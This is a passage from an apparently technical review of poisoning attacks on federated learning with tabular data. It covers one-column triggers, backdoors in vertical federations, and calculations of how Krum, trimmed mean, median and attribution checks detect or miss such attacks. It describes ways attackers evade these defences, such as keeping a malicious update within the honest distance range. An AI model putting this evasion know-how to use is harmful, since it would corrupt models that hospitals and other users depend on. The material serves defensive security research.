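Whether this is an improvement depends on what the attack success rate means. If it is accuracy on the altered test records, a fall to 0.012 means the defended model gets almost all of them wrong and must rely heavily on the poisoned column. If it is the share of altered records the model gets wrong, the defence looks effective, but some earlier results become very odd. The CIC model with 3% poisoning would then misclassify 95% of ordinary records but only 6% of altered ones.

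It is also unclear how a server could apply the defence in a federation. Nowroozi and colleagues describe sending the server a reduced dataset for training, but in federated learning the server has no records. They do not make clear whether the features are columns of the table or outputs of a hidden layer. If they are columns, a random subset is as likely to leave out a useful clean column as a poisoned one. If they are hidden-layer outputs, each may mix many columns, so dropping some would not isolate the poisoned column.

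### Backdoor triggers in one or a few columns

The evidence for backdoor triggers is much stronger, although the main study uses centralised training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues tested TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks designed for tables. The four main datasets covered forest cover, particle physics, loans and astronomy. The attacker could read and alter training records but knew nothing about the model.

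In the simplest attack, the attacker sets one column of a training record to its normal maximum plus 10% of its range and changes the record's label to the desired class. If blood pressure readings ran from 80 to 200 mmHg, the trigger would be 212. The attack success rate is the share of test records with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. With one exception, it reached about 100% for every model and dataset when 3% of the training records were poisoned, even with the trigger in the least effective column. Accuracy on records without the trigger stayed close to that of a clean model.

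A range check would catch a blood pressure of 212 in this example, so Pleiter and colleagues also built triggers from ordinary values. They set the three most important columns to their most common values, after checking that no clean record had the same combination. In a hospital's table, the trigger might be a typical age, blood pressure and cholesterol level that no real patient has together. This attack also reached about 100% success in most cases, but it needed up to 3% of the records to be poisoned. SAINT on the astronomy data was an exception, averaging 90%.

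Using each column's minimum value worked with far less poisoned data, at most 0.4% of the records in most cases. However, a rare value is easier to notice than a common one.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves all labels unchanged and adds the trigger only to records that already have the desired class. For TabNet on the forest data, this took about 121 poisoned records, compared with 37 when the attacker could also change labels. The clean-label attack was less reliable, especially for SAINT on datasets with more than two classes. Most attacks also worked on XGBoost, the boosted-tree model, although the clean-label attack on the forest data reached only 83%.

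In a federation of ten equal hospitals, 3% of all records is 30% of one hospital's records, so a single malicious hospital would have enough data to poison. Federated averaging would dilute its update, but honest hospitals would have no patients with a blood pressure of 212, so their data would not directly correct the model's response to that value. The centralised experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

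### The role of feature importance

Pleiter and colleagues found no general rule about whether more important columns make better triggers. They poisoned each numerical column in turn, at rates low enough for differences to appear. Important columns worked better on the particle physics data and on a synthetic dataset whose columns had similar distributions. On the loan data, less important columns often worked better for SAINT and FT-Transformer. Xie and colleagues had also favoured unimportant columns on loan data in an earlier federated attack that spread the trigger's features over several participants.

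Columns with most of their values in a narrow range also made better triggers than columns with evenly spread values. The choice of column could change the poisoning rate needed for a successful attack by a factor of at least twenty, but it made little difference once more than 3% of the records were poisoned.

Pleiter and colleagues also found that the attack left the importance ranking of features mostly unchanged. A trigger column that ranked first before poisoning, for example, still ranked first afterwards. A backdoor can thus give one column control over the prediction for some records without moving it up the overall ranking. This suggests that comparing importance rankings may not reveal a trigger, but it does not show what happens to the ranking when an attacker corrupts a column's ordinary values.

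### Defences against tabular triggers

The most effective defence Pleiter and colleagues tested was Spectral Signatures. It measures a hidden layer's activity for every training record, finds the main direction in which that activity varies, and identifies records that lie unusually far along it. In TabNet, this separated poisoned from clean records in most cases. It failed for the ordinary-value trigger on the particle physics data, where the trigger values already led a clean model to predict the attacker's class for most records.

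An attacker who knew about the defence could usually evade it by choosing the most common values in the desired class instead of those in the whole dataset. A more basic problem in a federation is that the server does not have the training records whose activity it would need to examine.

Fine-pruning works on the trained model instead, removing the neurons least active on clean data and then retraining the model on clean records. For FT-Transformer on the forest data, Pleiter and colleagues had to remove half the output neurons in the feed-forward layers before the backdoor disappeared. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%, then recovered to 92.1% after retraining on 20,000 clean records, while the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.2%. A federated server could do this only if it had enough clean records of its own. Its operator also would not know when to stop pruning, since measuring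 the attack's success requires knowing the trigger.

They also tried to find the trigger by setting one column to each possible value in turn and watching how the predictions changed. This needs only the model and some test records, so a server with a test set could do it. But an important column can change many predictions even in a clean model. On the forest data, high elevations made a clean model predict one class consistently, much as a trigger would. When the trigger was in slope, a less important column, these false alarms disappeared. The method also worked poorly for triggers spread over several columns, because changing only one column did not always activate the backdoor.

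### A regression backdoor with one or more malicious clients

Simonov's master's thesis, *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (2024), tested an attack on federated linear regression. The trigger is a region defined by ranges of many features, such as patients within certain ranges of age, weight and height. The attacker changes only the target value for records in that region and leaves the features unchanged. In this report's terms, the attack is label poisoning that depends on features, not feature-specific poisoning.

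Simonov used a table of 1,121 houses to predict prices and one of 4,683 patients to predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Converting categories into separate columns gave the tables 305 and 205 features. A typical trigger region used 50 to 60 of these features, and the attacker either set the target values in that region to the highest in the dataset or moved them part of the way there.

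The federation had ten clients, of which one to six were malicious, and 10% of the data lay in the trigger region. When the malicious clients held all the records in that region, a single attacker had almost no effect on the house price predictions but raised the average predicted warfarin dose in the region by at least 80%. Five attackers doubled the predicted house price and raised the predicted dose by as much as 450%. The error on ordinary warfarin records stayed below 0.01, with doses scaled from 0 to 1, unless six clients were malicious.

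The attack was weaker when Simonov divided the region's records evenly among all ten clients, and a single attacker had little effect on either dataset. The honest clients had correct target values for similar records, so their updates counteracted the attack. The malicious clients also had fewer records to poison, so the comparison does not separate the two causes. Simonov considers the even division more realistic, since an attacker would rarely be the only client with a certain kind of patient. A specialist hospital might be an exception.

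Simonov also tested FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that malicious clients push the model in the same direction. With two to six attackers, FoolsGold reduced the error in the trigger region to about the level for ordinary records. But it made the attack stronger when there was only one attacker, because that attacker's update resembled no one else's and so received the most weight. This is a serious weakness in a small federation of hospitals, where a single dishonest member may be the most plausible threat.

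### When the attacker owns the columns

In a vertical federation, one party may be the only source of a column, so if it corrupts that column, no other party has clean values to dilute the corrupted ones. Each party usually runs its columns through its own network, called a bottom model, and sends a server the output, a short list of numbers called an embedding, instead of the columns themselves. The server joins the embeddings and passes them to a top model, which makes the prediction.

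Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, studied a malicious party that wants the model to give a chosen answer, such as approval of a loan. In their replay attack, the party finds a record that the model confidently places in the desired class and stores its embedding. For an applicant the model would otherwise reject, the party sends the stored embedding in place of the applicant's own. In the stronger generation attack, the party constructs an embedding by making small changes and tracking how the model's output responds, using up to 300 queries.

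These attacks can work without poisoning during training. On tables of company bankruptcies and advertising clicks, the generation attack succeeded almost 99% of the time when the attacker held more than 30% of the features. For attackers with fewer features, Qiu and colleagues added a poisoning step, in which the attacker adds the same random pattern to its embeddings for 1% of the training records in the desired class. The top model learns to associate the pattern with that class and becomes more sensitive to the attacker's embedding. With this step, an attacker with only 10% of the features succeeded about 90% of the time on a two-class problem.

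That figure reflects both the poisoning and the attacker's replacement of its own embedding at prediction time. When Qiu and colleagues used only the planted pattern, without searching for a better embedding, the attack was mostly weak. It reached high success rates on the advertising data and on a set of film reviews, but only when the attacker held more than half of the features. The strongest version also requires the attacker to see the probabilities the model gives to each class. Without them, the attacks still performed well if the attacker knew the labels of 1% of the records and held more than 30% of the features in two-class problems, or more than half in problems with more classes.

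The attacks became more successful when the attacker kept 10% of the features and the rest were spread over more parties, up to ten in total. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a party with 10% of the features has more influence when no other party dominates the prediction. They also tested two defences, input transformation and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Both gave limited protection and usually made the model less accurate.

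An attack can also take place entirely during training. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) describes a party that groups its records into clusters that roughly match the classes, then swaps the embeddings of the most dissimilar clusters. For example, a hospital that supplied all the laboratory results could swap those of healthy and sick patients. The top model would learn the reversed relation and make wrong predictions when the hospital later sent the correct results.

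A sign flip changes the linear model's weight to $(1-2\alpha)\beta$. The attack can do more harm when one party is the only source of a column than in a horizontal federation, because that party can set $\alpha$ to 1, which reverses the weight to $-\beta$. The model could still fit the training data well, because the flipped column would be as informative as the original.

Tasneem tested the attack with two parties on two image datasets and on UCI-HAR, a table of smartphone measurements used to recognise human activities. Accuracy on UCI-HAR was 65.6% after the attack, but Tasneem gives no accuracy for a clean model, so the size of the drop is unknown. A detector that looked for unusual embeddings flagged only 0.7%, since each embedding came from a real record and was unusual only in combination with the other party's data.

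The evidence that the choice of swap matters comes from handwritten digits. Accuracy was 46.0% after the attacker swapped the most dissimilar clusters, 71.7% after it swapped random clusters, and 88.7% after it swapped random individual records. All of these tests replaced the embedding of the attacker's entire share of the features, so they do not measure the effect of reversing a single column.

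## Why can feature-specific poisoning be harder to see than untargeted poisoning?

The two main ways a server can check for poisoning are to measure the model's accuracy, if it has test records, and to look for an update unusually far from the others, if it can read individual updates. Altering one column may barely affect either measurement, because accuracy is insensitive to small errors in a weight and one column accounts for only a small part of an update. Simple models are enough to calculate the size of both effects.

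### Small errors in a weight

Take the earlier one-feature linear model, with $\beta=1$ and a variance of 1 for the random part of the outcome. A model with weight $w$ then has an average squared error of

$$L(w)=1+(1-w)^2$$

and its attributions are proportional to $w$. In the earlier noise attack with full local training, the weight falls from 1 to 0.9. The squared error rises by 1%, but every attribution shrinks by 10%. If the weight falls only to 0.95, the error rises by 0.25% and the attributions shrink by 5%.

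Other smooth losses behave in the same way near their minimum $w^*$, where the slope is zero:

$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12L''(w^*)\,(w-w^*)^2$$

Near the minimum, the loss changes roughly with the square of the error in a weight, while a linear model's attributions change in proportion to the error. If the model is still far from the minimum, for example because training stopped early, a small change in a weight can change the loss in proportion too.

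A 1% rise in squared error is hard to measure because squared errors vary so much from patient to patient. The server would need about 80,000 test records for the rise to be twice its standard error. About 1,600 would be enough if the server could run a clean model on the same records, but a server under attack may not have one. Attributions also have to be compared with a baseline, since a weight of 0.9 looks normal to anyone who doesn't know it should be 1.

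Classification accuracy can stay the same even when a weight changes a lot. In the earlier logistic model, two hospitals gave each patient a reading from the other class, which lowered the weight from 2 to 1.2. The attributions shrink by 40% on the log-odds scale, where a logistic model adds up its features. But the model still predicts a heart attack for everyone with above-average blood pressure, so its accuracy remains 84%. The average log loss, which also depends on the model's confidence, rises from about 0.36 to 0.39. With more features, accuracy would usually change a little, because some patients' predictions would depend on the balance between features.

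The server can make the check more sensitive by testing each hospital's model before averaging. In the noise example, a malicious hospital's own weight is 0.5, which raises the squared error by 25%. Averaging divides the error in the weight by 5 and the extra squared error by 25.

A server without test records could ask the clients to do the testing. In *SpyShield* (Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues, 2025), clients measure the accuracy of one another's models, and the server excludes any that score below the median. To protect privacy, the server first averages each model with several others, which would also dilute the effect of a poisoned column. The experiments use images, with flipped labels and random weights as the attacks.

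### One column in a large update

Suppose the hospitals train a neural network with 40 features and 64 units in its first hidden layer. That layer has 2,560 weights connecting features to units, 64 of them for blood pressure. Assume each weight in an honest update deviates independently from the average, with a standard deviation of $s$. The typical distance between an honest update and the average is then $s\sqrt{2560}$, or about $50.6s$.

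If a malicious hospital's poisoned column shifts its 64 blood pressure weights by $2s$ each, the distance becomes

$$\sqrt{2560s^2+64\,(2s)^2}=53.1s$$

This is an increase of only 5%. If the hospital instead poisons all 40 columns and shifts every weight by $2s$, the distance is 2.24 times the normal distance.

The server could measure the distance separately for each column. For the 64 blood pressure weights alone, the typical honest distance is $8s$, and the attack raises it to $17.9s$, again 2.24 times as large. Checking each column therefore makes the increase easier to detect, because the other 2,496 weights no longer dilute it.

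If the assumptions held exactly, chance would change an honest hospital's distance by only about 1.4%, so even the 5% increase would stand out. But real hospitals would also differ in $s$, because those with fewer records have noisier updates. If honest distances varied by 10%, a 5% increase would not stand out, but the 124% increase for the blood pressure weights still would. A second hidden layer of 64 units would add 4,096 weights and, if they varied in the same way, reduce the overall increase to about 2%.

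A per-column check should also look for unusually small distances. A hospital that replaces every blood pressure reading with the mean returns its first-layer blood pressure weights almost unchanged, while the honest hospitals' weights vary.

### Krum, trimmed mean and median

Several replacements for plain averaging limit the influence of Byzantine clients, meaning clients that may send arbitrary updates. *SoK* (2025), a survey of poisoning defences, distinguishes this robust aggregation from outlier detection, which identifies and removes abnormal updates.

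*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced Krum, which uses one client's update and discards the rest. Krum assumes that $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the update with the lowest total becomes the new global update. The proof that Krum resists malicious clients requires $n$ to be greater than $2f+2$.

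For ten hospitals and one attacker, Krum compares each update with its seven nearest neighbours. In the network example, the squared distance between two honest updates averages $5120s^2$, and between the malicious update and an honest one $5376s^2$. Krum would usually reject the malicious update, but the margin is only 5%. If the honest deviations come from chance differences between patients, a malicious hospital with 11% more records than each of the others would be just as close to them as they are to one another. With even more records, its update would be the one Krum is most likely to choose. If Krum chose it, the global model would receive the full shift of $2s$, whereas plain averaging would reduce the shift to about $0.2s$. Shifting all 40 columns would triple the squared distance, and a few extra records would not offset this.

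Trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median treat each weight separately. Trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for a weight, discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest, and averages the rest. *KeTS* (2025) points out that $k$ should be at least the number of attackers, so the method works only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The median uses the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even.

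These two rules never add up distances over the whole update, so concentrating the attack in one column does not help the attacker evade them. But they also fail to combine the evidence from that column's 64 weights. A deviation of $2s$ in a single weight is unremarkable, since about one honest value in 20 lies at least that far from the average. If the deviations are normally distributed, the malicious hospital's value is the highest of the ten only about two-thirds of the time. Both rules protect well against large shifts but much less against small ones. A shift of $2s$ moves the plain average by $0.20s$, the trimmed mean with $k=1$ by about $0.15s$, and the median by about $0.13s$. A shift of $10s$ moves the average by $1.0s$, while the other two still move by less than $0.2s$.

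None of the three identifies which column a client altered. They don't even identify which client is malicious, so *PoCQ* (2026) uses them only as references for accuracy and leaves their detection scores undefined. It also notes that Krum and trimmed mean need the number of attackers as an input.

An attacker who can edit its update can get around Krum more directly. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that a model with many parameters gives the attacker a lot of leeway, because small differences between honest updates add up to a large distance. As *Cronus* (2019) describes the attack, the attacker copies the average of the honest updates and makes one large change in a single coordinate. In the network example, the attacker could move one weight by $50s$, or all 64 blood pressure weights by $6.3s$ each, and still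 be no farther from the average than a typical honest hospital. Poisoned data would be unlikely to produce such an update, because the hospital's ordinary deviations in the other columns would remain.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a rule called Bulyan to reduce this leeway. *FedGraM* (2025) describes Bulyan as first applying a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates, then averaging, for each weight, the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. With ten hospitals and one attacker, Bulyan keeps eight updates and averages six values per weight. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining leeway shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ parameters.

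### When honest hospitals differ

Non-identical client data widens the honest range, and the attacked column may be one in which hospitals already differ. Suppose these differences add variation with a standard deviation of $2s$ to the blood pressure weights. The typical honest distance for this column is then $17.9s$, the same as the attacker's distance in the earlier calculation. A malicious hospital with the same added variation would be at $24s$, which is 34% above the typical honest distance, compared with 124% without the added variation.

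If the variation among honest hospitals has a single cause, such as differently calibrated cuffs, all 64 weights may move together. Their distances then vary widely, and about one in six honest hospitals would exceed $24s$. A check on this column would produce many false alarms unless the server knew from earlier rounds how each hospital usually differs. That knowledge would not help against a hospital that had poisoned its data from the start.

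The guarantees for robust aggregation weaken in the same way. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, for a slight variant of Krum, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the average squared distance between the honest updates and that average. The bound therefore allows a larger error when the honest hospitals' updates differ more. With $n = 10$ hospitals, of which $f = 1$ is an attacker, the factor is 6.75.

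### Early experiments on stealth

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) turned the server's accuracy and distance checks into explicit tests of stealth. To check accuracy, the server adds one client's update to the current model and compares its validation accuracy with that of a model built from all the other updates. To check distance, it compares the range of distances between that client's update and the others with the range among the other updates. The server flags the client if either difference exceeds a threshold.

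In the basic attack on clothing images, with ten clients, the attacker optimised its update only to make the global model misclassify a single chosen record, then multiplied the update by ten. The update failed both checks. The malicious client's model never came within ten percentage points of the global model's validation accuracy, the experiment's threshold.

Bhagoji and colleagues then made the attacker optimise for stealth too, by training on its own correct data and keeping its update close to the previous round's average from the other clients. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. Alternating between the attack and stealth objectives worked better. The resulting updates passed the accuracy check, and their distances overlapped with those of honest clients. On a table of US census records, the basic attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%, while the alternating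 version kept it at 84% and still made the model give the wrong answer for the chosen person with a confidence of about 0.7.

Robust aggregation did not reliably stop these attacks. Krum selected the alternating attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. It selected the basic attacker's update in 34 of 40, which made the model's overall accuracy extremely low. The alternating attack failed against the median, but the basic attack without any multiplication succeeded in 11 of 14 rounds. All the clients had similarly distributed data, which should have made the attacker easier to distinguish.

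Bhagoji and colleagues also compared explanations of a clean and a poisoned image model, using several methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. The resulting pictures were almost indistinguishable by eye. This is weak evidence about poisoned columns. They did not measure the differences numerically, and the attack aimed to change the answer for one record, so it could succeed without changing how the model used any feature in general. A 10% fall in one column's attribution would also be hard to see in a picture but easy to read from a table of numbers.

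### A one-sensor backdoor in aircraft engines

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent evidence in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. They trained a small neural network on simulated readings from 17 engine sensors to predict how many flight cycles remained before failure and whether failure was imminent. Each of the four clients had 50 engines. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with a mixture of two types.

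The malicious client planted a trigger in 30% of its 30-cycle training windows. In each of these windows, it set a compressor temperature in the last cycle to 3.5 standard deviations below average and changed both labels to indicate a healthy engine. This attack is a backdoor, not feature-specific poisoning. The attack success rate is the share of failing engines that the model classifies as healthy when the trigger is present.

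With plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time, while the typical error on ordinary data rose only from 16.59 to 16.86 cycles. Flipping the failure labels raised the error to 28.70, and multiplying the malicious update by −10 raised it to 84.03. Mitra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the clean and backdoored errors, but their test on five pairs of runs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the small size of the difference is better evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect from ordinary error.

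| Aggregation rule | Error, no attack | Error, backdoor | Backdoor success, four clients | Backdoor success, six clients | Backdoor success, harder data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16.59 | 16.86 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 16.72 | 17.35 | 49.8% | 18.2% | 92.6% |
| Median | 16.72 | 17.35 | 49.8% | 11.6% | 92.6% |
| Krum | 18.65 | 19.61 | 6.4% | 3.4% | 16.1% |

Trimmed mean and median give the same results with four clients because both average the two middle values. The harder data is also divided among four clients and covers six operating conditions instead of one.

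Krum did much better here than the network example would suggest. This is likely partly because the attacker changed labels as well as a sensor value, which probably moved many weights unrelated to that sensor. The way faults were distributed among the clients may also have helped. With four clients, Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbour. Two honest clients had the same type of fault, while only one honest client had the same mixture as the attacker.

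This protection reduced accuracy even without an attack, because Krum used only one client's update in each round. When the attacker flipped labels, Krum's average error was 23.81 cycles, and the results varied widely between runs. In one of the five runs, Krum settled on an honest client whose model fitted the combined test data badly, and the error reached about 41 cycles.

An attacker who planned for Krum might also evade it. Mitra and colleagues cite work by Foroughi and colleagues in which poisoning only a few important layers achieved up to 97% backdoor success despite trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. Changing only a few layers resembles changing only one column's weights, though the layers mix information from every column.

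The best rule varies across other experiments. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) tested data poisoning in models that rank search results. Krum generally worked better than trimmed mean or median, but worse on a smaller dataset. When 10% of clients were malicious, the median brought no significant improvement.

Untargeted attackers can also evade defences that examine updates. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used a coordinator to adjust malicious updates, cutting accuracy on images from over 90% to below 10% despite several defences. An accuracy check would reveal the damage immediately, but not which clients had caused it.

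### Comparing attacks that do equal damage

A smaller attack is harder to detect but usually does less damage, so it is unfair to compare a shift in one feature with the same shift in every feature. Suppose a linear model has 40 independent, standardised features, each with a correct weight of 1, and the noise variance is again 1. Lowering one weight by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error, while lowering all 40 by 0.1 adds 0.40.

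To do the same damage through one column, the attacker has to lower its weight by $0.1\sqrt{40}$, or 0.63. Both attacks then add 0.40 to the squared error and move the model's weights by the same total distance, so the one-column attack would be no harder to detect with an accuracy test or a distance measured over all the weights. That column's attributions would shrink by 63%, compared with 10% for each column in the broader attack, so a check on each column would find the one-column attack much more easily.

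However, the attacker may care less about overall error than about making the model underestimate the risk from high blood pressure. For a patient whose blood pressure is three standard deviations above average, lowering the blood pressure weight by 0.1 lowers the predicted risk score by 0.3. Changing only this weight adds 0.01 to the squared error. Lowering all 40 weights by 0.1 reduces blood pressure's contribution by the same 0.3 but adds 40 times as much error. An attacker with this goal is therefore harder to detect if it targets only the blood pressure column.

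Mitra and colleagues do not match their attacks in either way. Their backdoor leaves most ordinary predictions intact, while their strongest untargeted attacks multiply an update by −10. Nowroozi and colleagues compared feature poisoning with label flipping at similar poisoning rates, which does not make the damage equal. No published experiment appears to have compared one-column and all-column poisoning that cause equal damage.

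## How are attributions computed in a federation, and how much do they vary without an attack?

Computing a SHAP attribution requires a model, a record to explain and a background sample. In a federation, no party has all three for every hospital, because the server has the models but no patient records, while each hospital has records but sees only its own model and the global one. There are three practical ways to compute attributions despite this, and they detect different alterations.

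### Who explains which model

The server can use its own reference records, such as a public dataset with the same columns, to compute a separate set of attributions for each hospital's model. Because the records are the same for every model, any difference between two hospitals' attributions must come from their models.

Alternatively, the hospitals can explain the global model on their private records and send the server a summary, such as each column's average absolute attribution. They all explain the same model, so differences between the summaries come from the hospitals' data.

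Finally, the server can explain only the global model. This shows how the federation as a whole uses a column, but not which hospital caused a change.

To illustrate the differences, suppose that in the earlier one-feature linear model, two of the ten hospitals alter their blood pressure column, all hospitals train fully in each round, and the readings are normally distributed. The table gives the average absolute attribution of blood pressure once training has settled, as a percentage of its value in a clean federation.

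| Alteration | Server explains each hospital's model | Hospitals explain the global model | Server explains the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 1 | honest 100%, malicious 50% | honest 90%, malicious 127% | 90% |
| Flipped sign | 100% for all | 60% for all | 60% |
| Replacement by the mean | honest 100%, malicious 100% | honest 100%, malicious 0% | 100% |

Flipping the sign of blood pressure reverses its weight in the malicious hospitals' models without changing the weight's size. A server that explains each model would therefore miss the attack unless it kept the signs of the attributions, for example by checking whether they rise or fall with blood pressure. Replacing blood pressure with its mean leaves no trace in any of the models, but it is obvious in the malicious hospitals' summaries because a constant column has no variation to explain. An attacker who controls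 a hospital could hide this by falsifying its summary.

Hospitals can also send only a ranking of their features instead of a full summary. In *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*, Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues (2026) had five simulated clients rank their features and send only the ordered list of names. The server merged the lists to choose one set of features for all clients, which cut the inputs to about a third without a measurable loss of performance. But rankings can hide small shifts. In the earlier example, blood pressure scored 0.30 and age 0.24, so a 10% fall in the blood pressure score, to 0.27, would leave it in first place.

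### Secure aggregation

Almohammadi and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to infer or reconstruct training data from model updates. They add that formal protection requires an additional mechanism, such as secure aggregation, which their system lacks.

With secure aggregation, the server can compute the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. For example, each pair of hospitals can agree on a random number, which one hospital adds to its weight and the other subtracts. If the two weights are 0.5 and 0.9 and the random number is 7.3, the server receives 7.8 and −6.4. Neither number reveals a weight, but they add up to the correct total of 1.4.

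Secure aggregation hides each hospital's model from the server, so the server cannot explain those models separately. It can still explain the global model, and the hospitals can still send summaries. A compromise would be to aggregate the hospitals in two groups of five and explain each group's average model. If both malicious hospitals in the noise example were in the same group, that group's weight would be $0.8\beta$ and the other group's would be $\beta$. The difference would show which group to investigate, but not which hospitals in it.

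Summaries can reveal private information too. In *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines clients' explanations through secure multi-party computation. This protects each client's explanation but prevents the server from comparing them. Bonsignori and colleagues also consider the method impractical for some federations because it requires too much communication.

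### The background-data problem

If each hospital uses its own patients as the background, the same model can give contradictory explanations of the same patient. In the earlier linear example, a patient's blood pressure reading of 150 had an attribution of 0.4 against an average of 130. At a hospital serving an older population with an average of 155, the attribution would be −0.1.

In *Federated SHAP* (Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues, 2026), ten clients explained the same record with the same neural network, but each used its own background data. Some gave a feature a positive attribution, while others gave the same feature a negative one.

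Their solution is a shared background of 50 artificial records, which the clients build together by fuzzy clustering, where a record can belong partly to several clusters. The server sends out 50 provisional cluster centres, and each client calculates how strongly each of its records belongs to each cluster. For every cluster, the client returns only the total membership strength of its records and a weighted total of each feature's values. The server computes new centres from these totals, and the process repeats until the centres barely move. Given the same starting centres, the result is the same as if one party had clustered all the records together.

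Ducange and colleagues tested this on six tables with four to eight features, divided unevenly among ten clients. They kept the federated model fixed and changed only the background. They compared the results with a centralised calculation that used the entire training set as the background, which a real federation could not do. The discrepancy was up to three times smaller with the shared background than with random records drawn uniformly from each feature's range.

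In one run on a table of vowel sounds, the discrepancy was 2.23 with the shared background and 4.31 with random records. These are totals over 541 test records and five features, so the typical error per attribution was about 0.04 with the shared background and 0.08 with random records. An error of 0.04 can still matter for minor features. In one example record from Ducange and colleagues, three of the five attributions were only 0.02 in size.

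The choice of background matters less when comparing two linear models that use the same background, because each feature's attributions change in proportion to its weight, whatever the background. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because a feature's effect can depend on the values of other features.

Adding a little random noise to every client's real records and pooling the result worked about as well as clustering, but heavy noise often worked worse than random records. With clustering, the server might be able to reconstruct a client's records if it knows how many there are and that number is small relative to the number of clusters. Ducange and colleagues assume that all clients are honest, but a hospital with a poisoned column would also contribute its altered values to the shared background.

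### Combining the clients' explanations

Bonsignori and colleagues regard sending a reference set to the server as a privacy risk, so in their method, iFLASH, each client keeps its reference set private. To explain a record, the server sends it to every client. Each client computes SHAP values for the global model's prediction, using as its reference set 32 to 40 of its own records, which it selects by clustering. It returns the SHAP values with scores for their quality and for the model's performance on its data. Bonsignori and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP values may still reveal something about local data, and they offer no formal privacy guarantee.

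To compute the main quality score, faithfulness, the client replaces one feature at a time with its local average and records how the predicted probability changes. Faithfulness is the correlation between these changes and the SHAP values, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The server can use the scores to weight or exclude clients.

Bonsignori and colleagues compared eight ways of combining the explanations. With 12 or 16 clients, averaging only the most faithful quarter of explanations for each record worked best, and it beat a plain average on all three tables. (Their printed formula, on the usual definition of a first quartile, would keep three-quarters of the clients.) On a table of seven types of bean, divided evenly among 12 clients, this method had an average rank of 1.6 among 11 methods, compared with 5.4 for the shared background from Federated SHAP, 6.9 for plain averaging, and 8.6 for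 a centralised explainer with access to all the data. On a simpler task, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, Federated SHAP did about as well as iFLASH.

The advantage was smaller in federations of 50 to 150 clients. With 70 clients and moderately uneven data, plain averaging ranked higher than selecting the most faithful explanations. Bonsignori and colleagues suggest that errors in individual explanations cancel out when there are many clients.

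They also suggest that iFLASH can beat the centralised explainer because some clients have data especially suited to a given record. But iFLASH selects explanations by faithfulness and is then evaluated on faithfulness, so part of its advantage may come from the selection itself. On the bean data, average faithfulness was negative for every method, so even the best-scoring explanations are hard to trust.

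Individual clients' explanations are more useful for detecting poisoning than the combined explanation. With exact marginal SHAP values, a plain average of ten hospitals' explanations equals the explanation computed with one background in which every hospital has equal weight, so one unusual hospital contributes only a tenth of the result. In their review, Lopez-Ramos and colleagues also found that combining explanations across clients gave general insights but diluted patterns specific to one client.

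A server that compared the explanations before combining them could notice a hospital that had added 20 mmHg to every reading. That hospital's average would be 150 instead of 130, so its attribution for a patient with a reading of 150 would be 0 instead of 0.4. But an honest hospital with older patients could produce the same attribution. A sign flip around the average would not show up in a linear model, because it leaves the average unchanged. Bonsignori and colleagues did not test iFLASH with malicious clients.

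### Attribution shifts caused by federated training alone

Even if every client is honest, a federated model can rely on different features from a model trained on the pooled data. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, measured this difference on data from sensors and medical devices. They trained a logistic regression to recognise abnormal behaviour, once on pooled data and once by federated averaging with ten clients. Eight clients had data from industrial and other connected devices, and two had records from patient monitors. The clients had 71,980 records in total, each summarising one or more events.

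Because the model is linear on the log-odds scale, they could calculate exact SHAP values with the formula for linear models. They averaged each feature's absolute attribution over abnormal medical records from the test set, then subtracted the centralised model's average from the federated model's. Both models used the same records and feature averages, so any difference must come from a change in the feature's coefficient.

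The largest increases were in the median and mean of the TCP flags, the control bits that open, manage and close network connections. The importance rankings changed as follows.

| Feature | Rank, centralised model | Rank, federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation, mean | 1 | 1 |
| Body temperature, mean | 5 | 6 |
| TCP flags, maximum | 9 | 10 |
| TCP checksum, maximum | 10 | 12 |
| TCP flags, median | 11 | 5 |
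| Systolic blood pressure, mean | 12 | 30 |
| TCP flags, mean | 17 | 11 |

Blood pressure fell 18 places without an attack. An analyst who had only these rankings could easily conclude that someone had poisoned the column.

The federated model also detected far fewer abnormal medical records than the centralised model (29.0% compared with 99.5%). Robalino-Díaz and colleagues say badly scaled probabilities caused most of this loss, because Platt scaling, which refits the probabilities without retraining the model, raised detection to 99.0%. If applied to the log-odds, Platt scaling multiplies every feature's attribution by the same number, so it would restore the detection rate but leave blood pressure ranked 30th.

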